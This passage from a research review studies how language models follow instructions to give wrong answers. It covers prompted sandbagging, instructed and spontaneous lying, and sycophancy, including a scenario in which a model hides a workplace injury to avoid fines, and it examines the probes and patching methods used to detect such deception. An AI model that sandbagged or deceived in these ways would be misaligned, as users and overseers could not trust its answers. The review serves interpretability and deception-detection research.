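Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, checked this by asking the same 2,000 questions with the options rotated by one to nine places. Every letter then had different content, but the model's overall preferences among the letters barely changed. When told to underperform, it chose E on 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after rotation. Under the same instruction, its accuracy after rotation was 72.1% when the right answer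 was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with its normal accuracy of 38.0%.

The model's answers also still depended on the content of the questions. If it had chosen E half of the time regardless of the question, it would have been right on about half of the questions where E was correct. It was right on 72% of them, so it chose E more often when E was correct, whereas a model that avoids right answers would have chosen it less often.

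The results for individual questions were less clear. Cacioli had decided in advance to call the behaviour position-tracking only if the model kept the same letter on more than half of the questions after rotation. It kept the same letter on 37.3% and chose the same content under its new letter on 19.7%. On the remaining 43.0% it did neither, mostly moving among E, F and G. The model clearly tended to choose the middle of the list overall, but this tendency does not predict its answer to each question. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the letter from that of the position, because each letter always appeared in the same position.

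The problem is partly that "underperform" is vague. A weaker model would still get some questions right, so making random errors or favouring one letter would satisfy the instruction as well as inverting answers would. But vagueness doesn't fully explain Llama-3-8B's results. In Cacioli's first experiment, Llama-3-8B did not score below chance in any subject even when given the more precise instruction to choose the least likely option, which led the other two models to avoid right answers.

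Yet Llama-3.1-8B, an updated version of that model, inverted 92% of its correct answers on the plain true-false statements of Long and colleagues. One likely reason is that with two options, a model can give a wrong answer by choosing the other one, whereas with ten, it has to rank them. The models, prompts and difficulty also differed, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that a model's failure to invert its answers on a ten-option exam is a poor guide to whether it can invert true-false answers.

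### Why larger models once did worse

Before chat assistants became widespread, larger language models were often worse than smaller ones at following instructions to give wrong answers. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, compared prompts such as "Generate the correct answer" with "negated prompts" that asked for the incorrect answer. Most of these are inverted instructions in the sense used here, because the question itself stays the same.

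Researchers tested GPT-3 and OPT, a similar family of models, on 300 examples from each of nine datasets. Under the original prompts, larger models chose the correct answer more often. Under negated prompts, which asked for an incorrect answer, larger models chose one less often. The average of the two success rates stayed at about 50% at every model size. Models trained to follow instructions, such as InstructGPT, showed the same trend. Three 13-year-olds who answered a sample of the questions scored an average of 31.3 percentage points higher than the best method the researchers tried.

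A model that ignores the difference between the two prompts averages 50%. For example, if it gives the correct answer to 80% of the questions under both prompts, it scores 80% on the original prompt and 20% on the negated one, where correct answers count as failures. If it knew more, its first score would be higher and its second lower by the same amount.

The equations for k and c show how this trend can later reverse. Accuracy under an inverted instruction was B = k(1 − c) + (1 − k)/2. The success rate at giving wrong answers, W, is 1 − B, which simplifies to

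W = 1/2 + k(c − 1/2)

Greater knowledge makes the model better at the task if the compliance rate is above one half, and worse if it is below one half, because the second term is then negative. The following invented figures show what happens if knowledge grows steadily with model size but compliance rises late.

| Model | Share known (k) | Compliance rate (c) | Success at giving wrong answers (W) |
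|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.1 | 42% |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.2 | 32% |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.9 | 86% |

The medium model does worst because it can answer many questions correctly but rarely inverts its answers. Performance falls and then rises as models grow, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, found evidence for this explanation. Their test consists mainly of negated questions with two possible answers, such as what a child does not want, along with some ordinary questions followed by "choose the wrong answer". They measured separately how well models answered the original questions and how well they distinguished those questions from the negated ones. Accuracy on the original questions improved steadily with model size, while the ability to distinguish the two stayed low and then rose sharply, at a size that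 differed between model families. When models were shown worked examples with reasoning, the rise occurred at smaller sizes.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version was about twice the size of any model in the earlier tests. As model size increased, performance on negated questions fell and then recovered, but even the largest version was close to chance. When the prompt included one worked example with step-by-step reasoning, performance improved with each increase in size.

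Researchers disagree about what causes the initial decline. Jang and colleagues suggest that negated instructions are rare in training text and that a large model may treat the negation as a mistake. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do a simpler "distractor" task (answering the question without the negation) but can't yet ignore that task. Neither explanation has direct experimental support in these papers.

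*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Some of these tasks give familiar symbols new meanings, for example by redefining π as 462. Larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in training and less on the definition in the prompt. The rule that told Llama-2 to swap "True" and "False" also gives familiar words new meanings, which may be another reason the model mostly ignored it.

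McKenzie and colleagues also explain why larger models can score worse without failing at the task. They had people check the answer keys because larger models would almost certainly score worse on a true-false test with its labels switched. Even with no instruction to invert their answers, these models would give more correct answers, which the key would mark as wrong.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since most of the models had little or no training in following instructions. Gemma's 89% on opposite day is well above the tipping point of one half, but Llama-3.1-70B's 40% on plain statements is below it. A later model can therefore still have extensive factual knowledge and fail to invert most of its answers.

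### Habits from post-training

Modern models follow most instructions much better than GPT-3 did, but post-training rarely includes requests for mistakes, which may make such requests harder to follow. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can depart from habits learned in post-training. Its 1,012 tasks, in English and Chinese, include requests for deliberate typing errors, code without comments and advice without paragraphs or lists.

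One group of 186 tasks asks for deliberately incorrect answers. The model must answer an exact number of easy questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. In one example, it gets ten questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system and who wrote *Hamlet*, and must answer exactly five correctly. A second model checks the answers.

| Model | Score on English tasks | Score on Chinese tasks |
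|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Opus, with reasoning | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 75% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 58% | 95% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-reasoning version | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 14% |

This is harder than plain inversion because the model has to keep count. If the scoring requires the exact number of wrong answers, a model that inverted everything would fail, and so would one that made a single slip. Suppose a model must give five wrong answers and succeeds with each one 90% of the time. It would get all five wrong in only 59% of tasks (0.9 to the fifth power). If five wrong answers are required, a score of 90% implies success on about 98% of the individual wrong answers. The best reasoning models of 2025 could therefore give wrong answers to easy questions very reliably. But they could choose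 any wrong answer, so the result is less informative about their stored judgements than a true-false test would be.

Models that reason before replying generally did much better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model interpret an unusual request, draft a reply and check it. In this task, a model can first list the correct answers and then decide which ones to replace. A model that replies immediately has to combine these steps, and its default is usually the correct answer. However, the two Qwen3 versions may also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them.

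Reasoning was not enough either. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it replies, had one of the lowest scores on these tasks despite doing well on several other parts of the benchmark. ByteDance's reasoning model Doubao-Seed-1.6 was allowed to answer only one of five questions correctly, but it answered all five correctly.

Training habits are a plausible explanation, and another result supports it. When the researchers sampled 32 replies to each task across the whole benchmark and kept the best, four of five models scored close to 90% or higher. The models could evidently produce the requested behaviour, even if they usually did not. But the benchmark does not distinguish a habit of giving right answers from training that specifically discourages false ones, because either would lead a model to answer correctly when told not to.

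### Evidence from 2026 models

No published study appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 on plain true-false questions with an inverted instruction. This is a gap in the evidence because the three main studies used models from 2023 to 2025, and results differ widely between models. The experiment would be simple. If a model answers 99% of the questions correctly under the straight instruction, its accuracy scores under the two instructions determine its flip rate to within two percentage points.

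*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tested a related task. It asked three models to give false answers, then measured how likely each model considered its own answer to be true. When a model did give a false answer, its average rating was between 0.05 and 0.12, where 1 means certainly true. The models could therefore still recognise these answers as false. The ratings cover only the deceptive answers, so they do not measure how often the models complied.

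There is also some evidence that current models still fall back on familiar answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave 18 models very basic tasks and examined 5,552 wrong responses. In 8% of them, the model answered the well-known version of a question and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. One model gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. This is a small share of the mistakes, and an explicit instruction to invert is harder to miss than a changed word in a riddle. The best current models therefore seem likely to follow such an instruction at a high rate on easy facts, but nobody has measured this.

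## Where inside the model is the answer turned around?

One explanation of inversion is that a model first works out whether a statement is true and then negates the result. Testing this requires access to the model's activations, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

On this account, the early and middle layers separate true statements from false ones, as they would under a straight instruction. The inversion instruction changes how the model then uses this distinction, so that true statements lead to "False" and false ones to "True". The last layers turn the result into a word. If this is right, a truth probe trained on straight examples should work in the early layers of a model that is inverting its answers and give reversed results in the later ones. Interfering with the layers in between should make the model give the true answers again.

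### Parallel and opposite truth directions

Researchers compare the truth directions under the two instructions to check where a probe stops working. The table uses invented activations with two numbers each. The straight activations are the same at every layer for simplicity.

| Instruction and layer | True statement | False statement | Direction from false to true | Cosine similarity to straight direction |
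|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | +3, −3 | 1 |
| Inverted, early layer | 5, 2 | 2, 5 | +3, −3 | 1 |
| Inverted, middle layer | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | +3, +3 | 0 |
| Inverted, late layer | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | −3, +3 | −1 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, or anti-parallel.

The earlier probe, which subtracts the second number from the first, would get both inverted examples right at the early layer. At the middle layer, it would score both as 0, although a new probe that added the two numbers could still tell them apart, scoring them 10 and 4. At the late layer, the earlier probe would still separate the examples but with the labels swapped, so it would get both wrong.

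### The reversal in Llama-2-70B and newer models

Campbell and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama-2-70B-chat, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers trained a truth probe on each head's output under one instruction and tested it under the other. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes still worked, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many probes scored far below chance, some as low as 10%, and the truth directions under the two instructions became opposite.

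The result from the earlier layers is more informative. The true answer and the prescribed answer are always opposites under an inverted instruction, so a probe that tracked the prescribed answer would have scored about 10% in those layers instead of 90%. After the reversal, the probe could be detecting a negated judgement or just the word that the model is about to produce. These are hard to distinguish because the true and prescribed answers always match in straight examples, a problem that Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversed signal represents truth, the intention to lie or the answer word.

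In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in three newer and smaller models, using 156 differently worded instructions to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the two truth directions start out parallel, begin to separate at about layer 9, pass through a right angle and end up nearly opposite. Partway through this gradual change, a probe trained on straight examples could score near chance even though the truth was still readable in another direction.

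The researchers measured this rotation by the largest drop in cosine similarity from the first half of the layers to the second. The maximum possible drop is 2. The drop averaged 1.45 when the model gave false answers as instructed and 1.03 when the model failed to, although the lower figure comes from only six prompts.

Rotation also occurs when the model isn't asked for a false answer. Yang and colleagues described two people, Alice and Bob, sitting opposite each other, with a plant on Alice's left. When they asked where the plant was from Bob's point of view, the direction separating left from right rotated by almost as much (1.40). The model's judgement of where the plant is doesn't change here; it only has to convert one answer into another. On the negation account, it does the same when it inverts a true-false answer.

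Their evidence on when rotation does not occur is less clear. They report rotation for sycophancy, where a model is told to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, but not for ordinary errors. Their statistical test does not support this contrast. For sycophancy, 63% of random relabellings of the statements gave a rotation at least as large as the real one, so the result could easily be due to chance. The rotation for ordinary errors was smaller but statistically significant.

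### Copying activations from a straight run

Probes show what someone can read from the activations, but not what the model uses. Activation patching, which Du and colleagues used on true and false statements, directly tests what the model uses. Here, the researcher copies activations from a straight run into an inverted run of the same statement. If the answer to "Tokyo is in Japan" changes from "False" to "True", the copied activations must contain something that affects the answer.

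Campbell and colleagues copied the output of all the attention heads in five neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this for layers 19 to 23, just before the probes reverse, raised the inverting model's accuracy from 2% to 63%.

They then searched for the heads responsible. Using 50 science statements, they patched all 320 heads in these layers except one, and repeated this for each head. Accuracy fell for only 46 of the omitted heads. Patching just those 46, 0.9% of the model's total, raised accuracy to 83% on the full set of science statements, which was better than patching all 320. The researchers suggest that some of the other heads push the answer the wrong way, or that patching so many heads adds noise.

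Patching the 46 heads worked less well on some other topics. The table gives accuracy for two lying instructions, each with a different scripted opening to the reply. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the share of the gap between inverted and straight accuracy that patching closed.

| Lying instruction | Statements | Straight | Inverted | Inverted and patched | Gap closed |
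|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the wrong answer | Science facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 86% |
| Always give the wrong answer | Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 33% |
| Always give the wrong answer | Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 62% |
| Answer "in a lying manner" | Science facts | 99.4% | 2.5% | 98.1% | 99% |
| Answer "in a lying manner" | Inventions | 93.7% | 7.9% | 89.0% | 95% |
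| Answer "in a lying manner" | Chemical elements | 89.2% | 19.4% | 91.4% | 103% |

The 46% on chemical elements is better than it looks, because the model scored only 65% on them under the straight instruction. The 40% on inventions is a real weakness. Patching the same heads worked much better with the second instruction, even though the researchers had chosen them using the first. With a third instruction, to answer "in an inaccurate manner", patching raised accuracy on science facts to only 44%.

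Patching also worked in the opposite direction. Copying the 46 heads' output from an inverted run into a straight one lowered accuracy on science facts from 96% to 19.5%. When the instruction was to answer "in a deceptive manner", however, accuracy fell only to 71%. These heads therefore matter a good deal, but their effect depends on how the instruction is worded.

Yang and colleagues got a comparable result in Llama-3.1-8B by copying average activations from lying runs into honest ones. A handful of heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, accounted for most of the effect on the answer. As they patched more of the important heads, the answers changed and the truth direction rotated further, while patching random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the false answers have a common cause, but not that the rotation produces the answers.

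Patching is also limited as evidence for negation because the activations copied from a straight run may already contain the right answer to the statement. If the inverting model then answers correctly, it may be using the copied answer, so the result does not show that it had worked out the truth itself.

### Probes trained on the instructed answer

Long and colleagues studied every layer of the two models that complied best in their tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On simple statements, their probes were most accurate near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. Under the deceptive prompt, one of their two types of probe performed at chance in Llama's first six layers and reached 80% accuracy by layer 15. In Gemma, its accuracy rose from 53% at layer 14 to 84% at layer 21.

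These probes learned to predict the answer the instruction called for. "Tokyo is in Japan" had the label "True" under the truthful prompt and "False" under the deceptive one, and the labels of all the other statements were swapped in the same way. The researchers trained a new probe for each prompt, so each probe could learn whichever set of labels it was given. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations still separate true statements from false ones, but not whether they represent the truth or the prescribed answer at that point.

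Long and colleagues nevertheless argue that the factual signal survives, because a single dividing plane in activation space predicts the instructed answer under all three of their prompts. But training separate probes does not test whether a single plane works across prompts. Even if one plane did predict the instructed answer under both truthful and deceptive prompts, that would suggest the factual signal does not survive, because the plane's output would change with the instruction while the facts stayed the same. The transfer test in Llama-2-70B is better evidence, since it applies the same probe under both instructions.

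Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a list of activations as a much longer list of "features", most of which are zero for any given text. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, and the longer list is meant to separate them. The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer, and those for Llama had about 128,000.

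For each prompt, the researchers averaged the features over a set of statements. In Llama, the averages for the truthful and deceptive prompts moved sharply apart between layers 10 and 16. The averages for the truthful and neutral prompts stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The same pattern appeared on simple statements about cities and on the more varied CommonClaim set.

This shows that the deceptive instruction has a large effect in the middle layers, but not that the representation of truth flips there. Averaging over true and false statements can hide a flip. In the invented example above, the early-layer activations (5, 2) and (2, 5) average to (3.5, 3.5). At the late layer, the true and false statements have swapped places, but the average is the same. The shift that Long and colleagues measured could therefore come from the model representing the instruction to be dishonest.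 Some individual features fit this reading. One feature at layer 16 was active almost exclusively under the truthful prompt, and one at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive prompt. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no causal tests, such as changing these features to see whether the answers would change.

### How a false answer takes shape

Open questions make the process easier to follow, because the model has to produce a particular wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia. They used a "logit lens", which converts the activations at a middle layer into a word as if that layer were the last.

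In this example, the right answer was available before the model settled on a wrong one. The lens showed the correct answer, Canberra, in the late layers at the question mark that ended the prompt. Then, at one of the few fixed marker tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply, it showed several wrong answers, including Sydney and Perth. The model answered "Melbourne".

To test whether the marker tokens mattered, the researchers set parts of the model's output at those tokens to zero and averaged the effects over 200 prompts. They began with the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Zeroing their output in the first 15 layers made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The markers took in information about the subject of the question at around layer 10 and about the instruction to lie at layers 11 and 12. The final token before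 the reply collected the result at around layer 13. The same interventions had much less effect when the model was answering truthfully. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

Campbell and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the relevant computation happens before the final token. Patching their 46 heads at that token alone raised accuracy on science facts to only 9%. Patching the last 10 tokens raised it to 35%, the last 15 to 70% and the last 20 to 81%. The scripted opening of the reply was about a dozen tokens long, so the largest gain, between 10 and 15 tokens, came roughly where the user's message ended.

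Huan and colleagues found that a few attention heads were essential for lying. They chose questions that Llama-3.1-8B almost always answered correctly when asked normally and falsely when told to lie. Setting the output of 12 of its 1,024 heads to zero reduced its false answers to about the level of its ordinary errors. The effect carried over to longer replies. When asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed it described the founder of Amazon.

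Unlike patching, setting heads to zero does not bring in a right answer from another run, so the model must still be able to produce the truth after being told to lie. But the zeroed heads may be the ones that pass on the instruction, in which case the model would be answering as if it had not been told to lie. The result therefore does not show that the model had already worked out the right answer each time it gave a false one.

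### False answers that nobody requested

These findings may or may not apply when a model misleads someone without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt gave the model a role and a relevant fact. In the instructed version, the model was also told to answer honestly or deceptively. In the spontaneous version, it had a reason to deceive but no instruction. In one case, the model compiles a factory's safety logs and knows that a failed guard led to an injury, but reporting this would bring heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

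Luikham calculated the direction separating honest from deceptive replies in each situation. The two directions were clearly related but far from identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

Probes trained on spontaneous deception identified instructed deception with 98% accuracy. Probes trained on instructed deception identified spontaneous deception with at most 89% accuracy, close to the 93% for probes both trained and tested on spontaneous deception. But when distinguishing between honest replies, fabrications and omissions, probes trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. They classified almost all honest replies correctly, and their main error was classifying deceptive replies as honest.

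Yang and colleagues found a similar imbalance. They trained a classifier to distinguish three kinds of behaviour by the path that activations take through the layers, where guessing would be 33% accurate. After training on requested lies, the classifier was 68% accurate on role-play scenarios with only an incentive to lie, such as selling a product. Accuracy in the reverse direction was 76%. One possible reason is that an explicit instruction leaves a strong signal of its own, which a probe can learn to detect but which is missing when nobody has asked for a false answer.

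Timing is another difference. Luikham's probes could barely predict spontaneous deception just before the reply began (53%, where chance is 50%), and the signal appeared only in the reply itself. Just before the reply, the directions for the two kinds of deception were also almost unrelated.

Luikham also added the directions to the model's activations, or subtracted them, to test whether they affect behaviour. Adding the instructed direction to spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it turned 97% of fabricated replies into honest ones, but random directions did the same for 35%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 29 replies, and another language model did the scoring. The overlap between the two kinds of deception therefore seems to affect what the model does, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The prompts also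 supplied the relevant facts, so the study concerns whether a reply is deceptive, not whether the model still represents something it learned in training.

Sycophancy tests the negation account more directly, because the model has to know the facts and the user supplies only a wrong opinion. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion affected the final token from about layer 12, while the model retrieved its own answer only from layer 17. The opinion therefore influenced which answer the model retrieved, and the researchers found no sign that the model first retrieved the right answer and then replaced it. Removing a small set of heads that carried the opinion greatly reduced sycophancy and barely changed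 accuracy on ordinary questions.

Pandey (2026) concluded instead, in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, that models detect the user's error but agree anyway. When Pandey removed a set of Gemma-2-2B's heads that respond to false statements, the model agreed with mistaken users 81% of the time, up from 28%, but its accuracy in judging facts did not fall. Both findings could be correct, since some heads may carry the user's opinion while others signal that something is wrong with it. A model can also detect an error without retrieving the right answer.

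In seven models, Pandey also compared the heads most involved in sycophancy with those most involved in instructed lying. The overlap ranged from 10 of the top 40 heads in Phi-4 to 25 of the top 34 in Qwen3-8B, where chance would give about one. Models therefore use some of the same heads for requested and unrequested falsehoods, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a model can reach a wrong answer without negating a right one.

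### Is the inverted answer built from the true one?

In a few open models, researchers can read the truth of simple statements from activations before the reversal, even while the model is inverting its answers. It is less certain that the model uses this signal to produce the inverted answer. A researcher could test this directly by changing the signal but not the instruction, for example by altering the early activations for "Tokyo is in Japan" to resemble those for a false statement. If the inverting model then changed its answer from "False" to "True", the answer would have to depend on the truth signal.

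Campbell and colleagues came closest to this by removing information about truth from the activations, so that no linear probe could recover it. They did this five layers at a time, in both straight and inverted runs. Accuracy changed most when they removed it from layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29, which suggests that the answers depend on this information. But the reversal also happens around these layers, so they may have removed a signal that the model had already started to negate.

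None of these experiments used ethical questions. The closest comparison is Pandey's, which tested agreement on facts and agreement on contested opinions in five models. Pandey found that both involved many of the same heads, but their directions were almost at right angles. A truth direction found with statements about cities may therefore reveal little about how a model judges a moral dilemma, even if the model inverts both answers equally well.

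## If a truth probe flips, has the judgement changed?

If a truth probe reverses when a model is told to invert its answers, the model's activations must have changed, but its judgement may not have. Lampinen and colleagues found a clear case of this in Gemma 3 27B with the opposite-day prompt, then changed how they trained the probe so that it would track the facts rather than the instruction.

### The flip on opposite day

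The researchers gave Gemma each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the activations while the model read the answer, and trained a probe to predict which answers were factually correct. They used 90% of the general questions for training and kept the rest for testing. Because they supplied both answers, they could compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, whichever one Gemma would have chosen.

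With no conversation before the question, the probe cleanly separated right from wrong answers to the test questions. After the opposite-day instruction and Gemma's scripted reply, much of this separation disappeared. After the two examples of inverted answers, wrong answers scored higher than right ones. A probe for ethical answers flipped too. Qwen3 14B showed the same changes with more noise.

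To track the flip, Lampinen and colleagues used a margin score. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, and then added up the differences:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

The scores are the log-odds that the answer is factually correct, so 0 means a 50% probability, +3 about 95% and −3 about 5%. The table shows invented scores for one of the questions, "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The right answer is "No".

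| Point in the conversation | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | +3 | −2 | 5 |
| After the instruction | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| After both examples | −1 | +2 | −3 |

A probe that simply scored "Yes" higher than "No" would get a total margin of zero, because "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. The reversal therefore can't come from a preference for one word. But the total can hide differences between questions, since one large positive margin can outweigh several small negative ones.

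The flip could mean either that Gemma now represents falsehoods as true or that the probe was tracking the prescribed answer all along. On opposite day, "Yes" becomes the prescribed answer to the question about sound, so a probe for prescribed answers should score it higher.

Lampinen and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible. They suggest that the probe may detect the behaviour the model treats as correct, which normally matches the facts because post-training rewards factual answers.

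### Training the probe under both instructions

To fix this, they added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, alongside the plain ones. "No" is the factually correct answer to the question about sound in both versions, but it is the prescribed answer in only one. A probe that follows the prescribed answer will fit the plain half of the data and get the opposite-day half wrong. Training therefore has to find a direction that separates factually correct from incorrect answers in both halves, if one exists.

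Perhaps the clearest use of inverted instructions in research on what models store is to separate a model's judgement from its instruction-following. This requires cases where the two call for different answers and little else has changed. Unlike a reversed question or a persona, an inverted instruction provides such a case for every question.

A mixed probe that works is also informative because it couldn't succeed just by combining the prescribed answer with information about which instruction was in force. Jayabahu makes this point about a similar experiment, and a little algebra shows why it holds. Let p be +1 if an answer is the prescribed one and −1 if it isn't, and let s be 0 under a straight instruction and 1 under an inverted one. A linear probe that had only these two numbers to work with would compute

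score = w × p + v × s + b

where w, v and b are fixed numbers. To classify every answer correctly, it would need the following scores.

| Answer and instruction | p | s | Score | Must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, straight | +1 | 0 | w + b | positive |
| Right answer, inverted | −1 | 1 | −w + v + b | positive |
| Wrong answer, straight | −1 | 0 | −w + b | negative |
| Wrong answer, inverted | +1 | 1 | w + v + b | negative |

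The scores of the two right answers add up to v + 2b, and so do the scores of the two wrong answers. The first sum must be positive and the second negative, which is impossible. If a linear probe succeeds under both instructions, the activations must therefore contain a further signal that follows the truth. The model may have kept this signal from its original judgement or recomputed it later.

Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer for their mixed probe partly for how well it performed on held-out questions in both settings, and used it for the rest of their experiments. Factual correctness became readable around layers 24 to 26, roughly a third of the way through the model. The result makes it unlikely that opposite day simply replaces Gemma's judgements with their opposites.

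However, the probe's training data included the same opposite-day prompt, so its success on that prompt does not show that it would work on a differently worded inversion. It still reversed on some questions during long role-play conversations. The researchers also took their readings after the model had answered, so the signal they found could not have influenced which answer it chose.

### Why straight examples can't identify a truth probe

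Jayabahu set out the problem with straight-only training more formally in September 2026, using the game described earlier. In that game, a model should report a secret digit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The prompt states the digit, for example as "The access flag is currently set to 1". In the main version, the user also supplies a code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, and the letters change on every trial, so the prescribed answer is not tied to any particular letter.

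On every ally trial, the true digit and the prescribed answer are the same, which is the perfect aliasing mentioned earlier. Training a probe on these trials to predict the truth therefore produces the same probe as training it to predict the prescribed answer.

An example with four trials shows the consequence. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is +1 if the secret digit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the second encodes the prescribed answer in the same way. A probe adds the first number to twice the second.

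| User | Secret digit | Prescribed answer | Activations | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −1, −1 | −3 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | +1, +1 | +3 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | −1, +1 | +1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | +1, −1 | −1 |

The probe is right on every ally trial, but it would be with any two positive weights, so those trials give no reason to prefer one such pair over another. On the rival trials it gives the higher score to the digit 0, which matches the prescribed answer instead of the truth. If the weights were swapped, so that the first number counted double, the probe would be right about the truth on all four trials.

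Jayabahu measures the probes by AUROC. This is the share of all pairs of one trial labelled 1 and one labelled 0 in which the trial labelled 1 gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed probe has an AUROC of 0.

In the example, the two rival trials form a single pair. The probe's AUROC is 0 if the labels are the true digits and 1 if they are the prescribed answers. The two figures always add up to 1 under inversion, because swapping the labels turns every correctly ordered pair into an incorrectly ordered one. With two rival trials for each digit, there would be four pairs. A probe that ordered one of them correctly by the true digits would have an AUROC of 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

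When a truth probe falls far below chance on a deceptive model, researchers could equally report that a probe for the prescribed answer kept working. The low score doesn't mean the information is missing, because flipping the sign of a perfectly reversed probe makes it perfect. But the score also doesn't show whether the model still represents the truth separately from the prescribed answer.

### The same activations with a different probe

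To find out, Jayabahu trained a second set of probes on ally and rival trials together, labelling every trial with the true digit. The table compares the AUROC of the two kinds of probe on the same held-out rival trials, at each model's final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
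| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs. The true digit was perfectly readable from Gemma's activations, but a researcher who applied only the ally-trained probe to those same activations might conclude that Gemma had come to represent the false digit as true. The two instructed models show the same contrast, and they are the closest to an ordinary inverted instruction because their false answers came from a prompt and not from extra training.

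The ally-trained probes did not reverse in the last two models, which gave every rival the same answer whatever the digit was. These models may never have computed the opposite digit for rivals, which would have left no strong signal of the prescribed answer for the probe to pick up.

Whether a probe reverses also depends on the layer. In every model whose ally-trained probe reversed at the final layer, an ally-trained probe at some earlier layer was perfect. In one Gemma run, the AUROC had fallen to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and it was zero from layer 29 to the end. This resembles the reversal that Campbell and colleagues saw in the later layers of Llama-2-70B.

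The comparison is weaker because Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' scores on held-out ally trials. On rival trials alone, a probe that had learned the prescribed answer with its sign reversed would also score 1.000. The mixed probes probably did not learn this, since their training labels followed the truth for both kinds of user. Across four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the ally-trained and mixed directions was also 0.53 to 0.59, whereas a simple reversal would give −1. Still, the algebra above requires success under both instructions, and the recorded scores cover only rival trials.

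### Retraining a probe for each prompt

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model they compare. Jayabahu shows that this can create an apparent flip even when the model stays the same. The experiment used 15 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals, all given to Llama-3.1-8B. One served as the reference, and the other 14 were for testing.

When a single probe was trained on the reference wording and applied unchanged to the rest, its AUROC on rival trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. With a new ally-trained probe for each wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which makes it look as if some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth and others did not.

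For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified the held-out ally trials perfectly. The usual check, testing a probe on new examples of the kind it was trained on, therefore did not reveal that one of them would fail. Differences in the model's behaviour do not explain why the new probes' scores varied so much between wordings. Under two wordings, the model deceived rivals almost equally often (80.3% and 80.5% of the time), but the new probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

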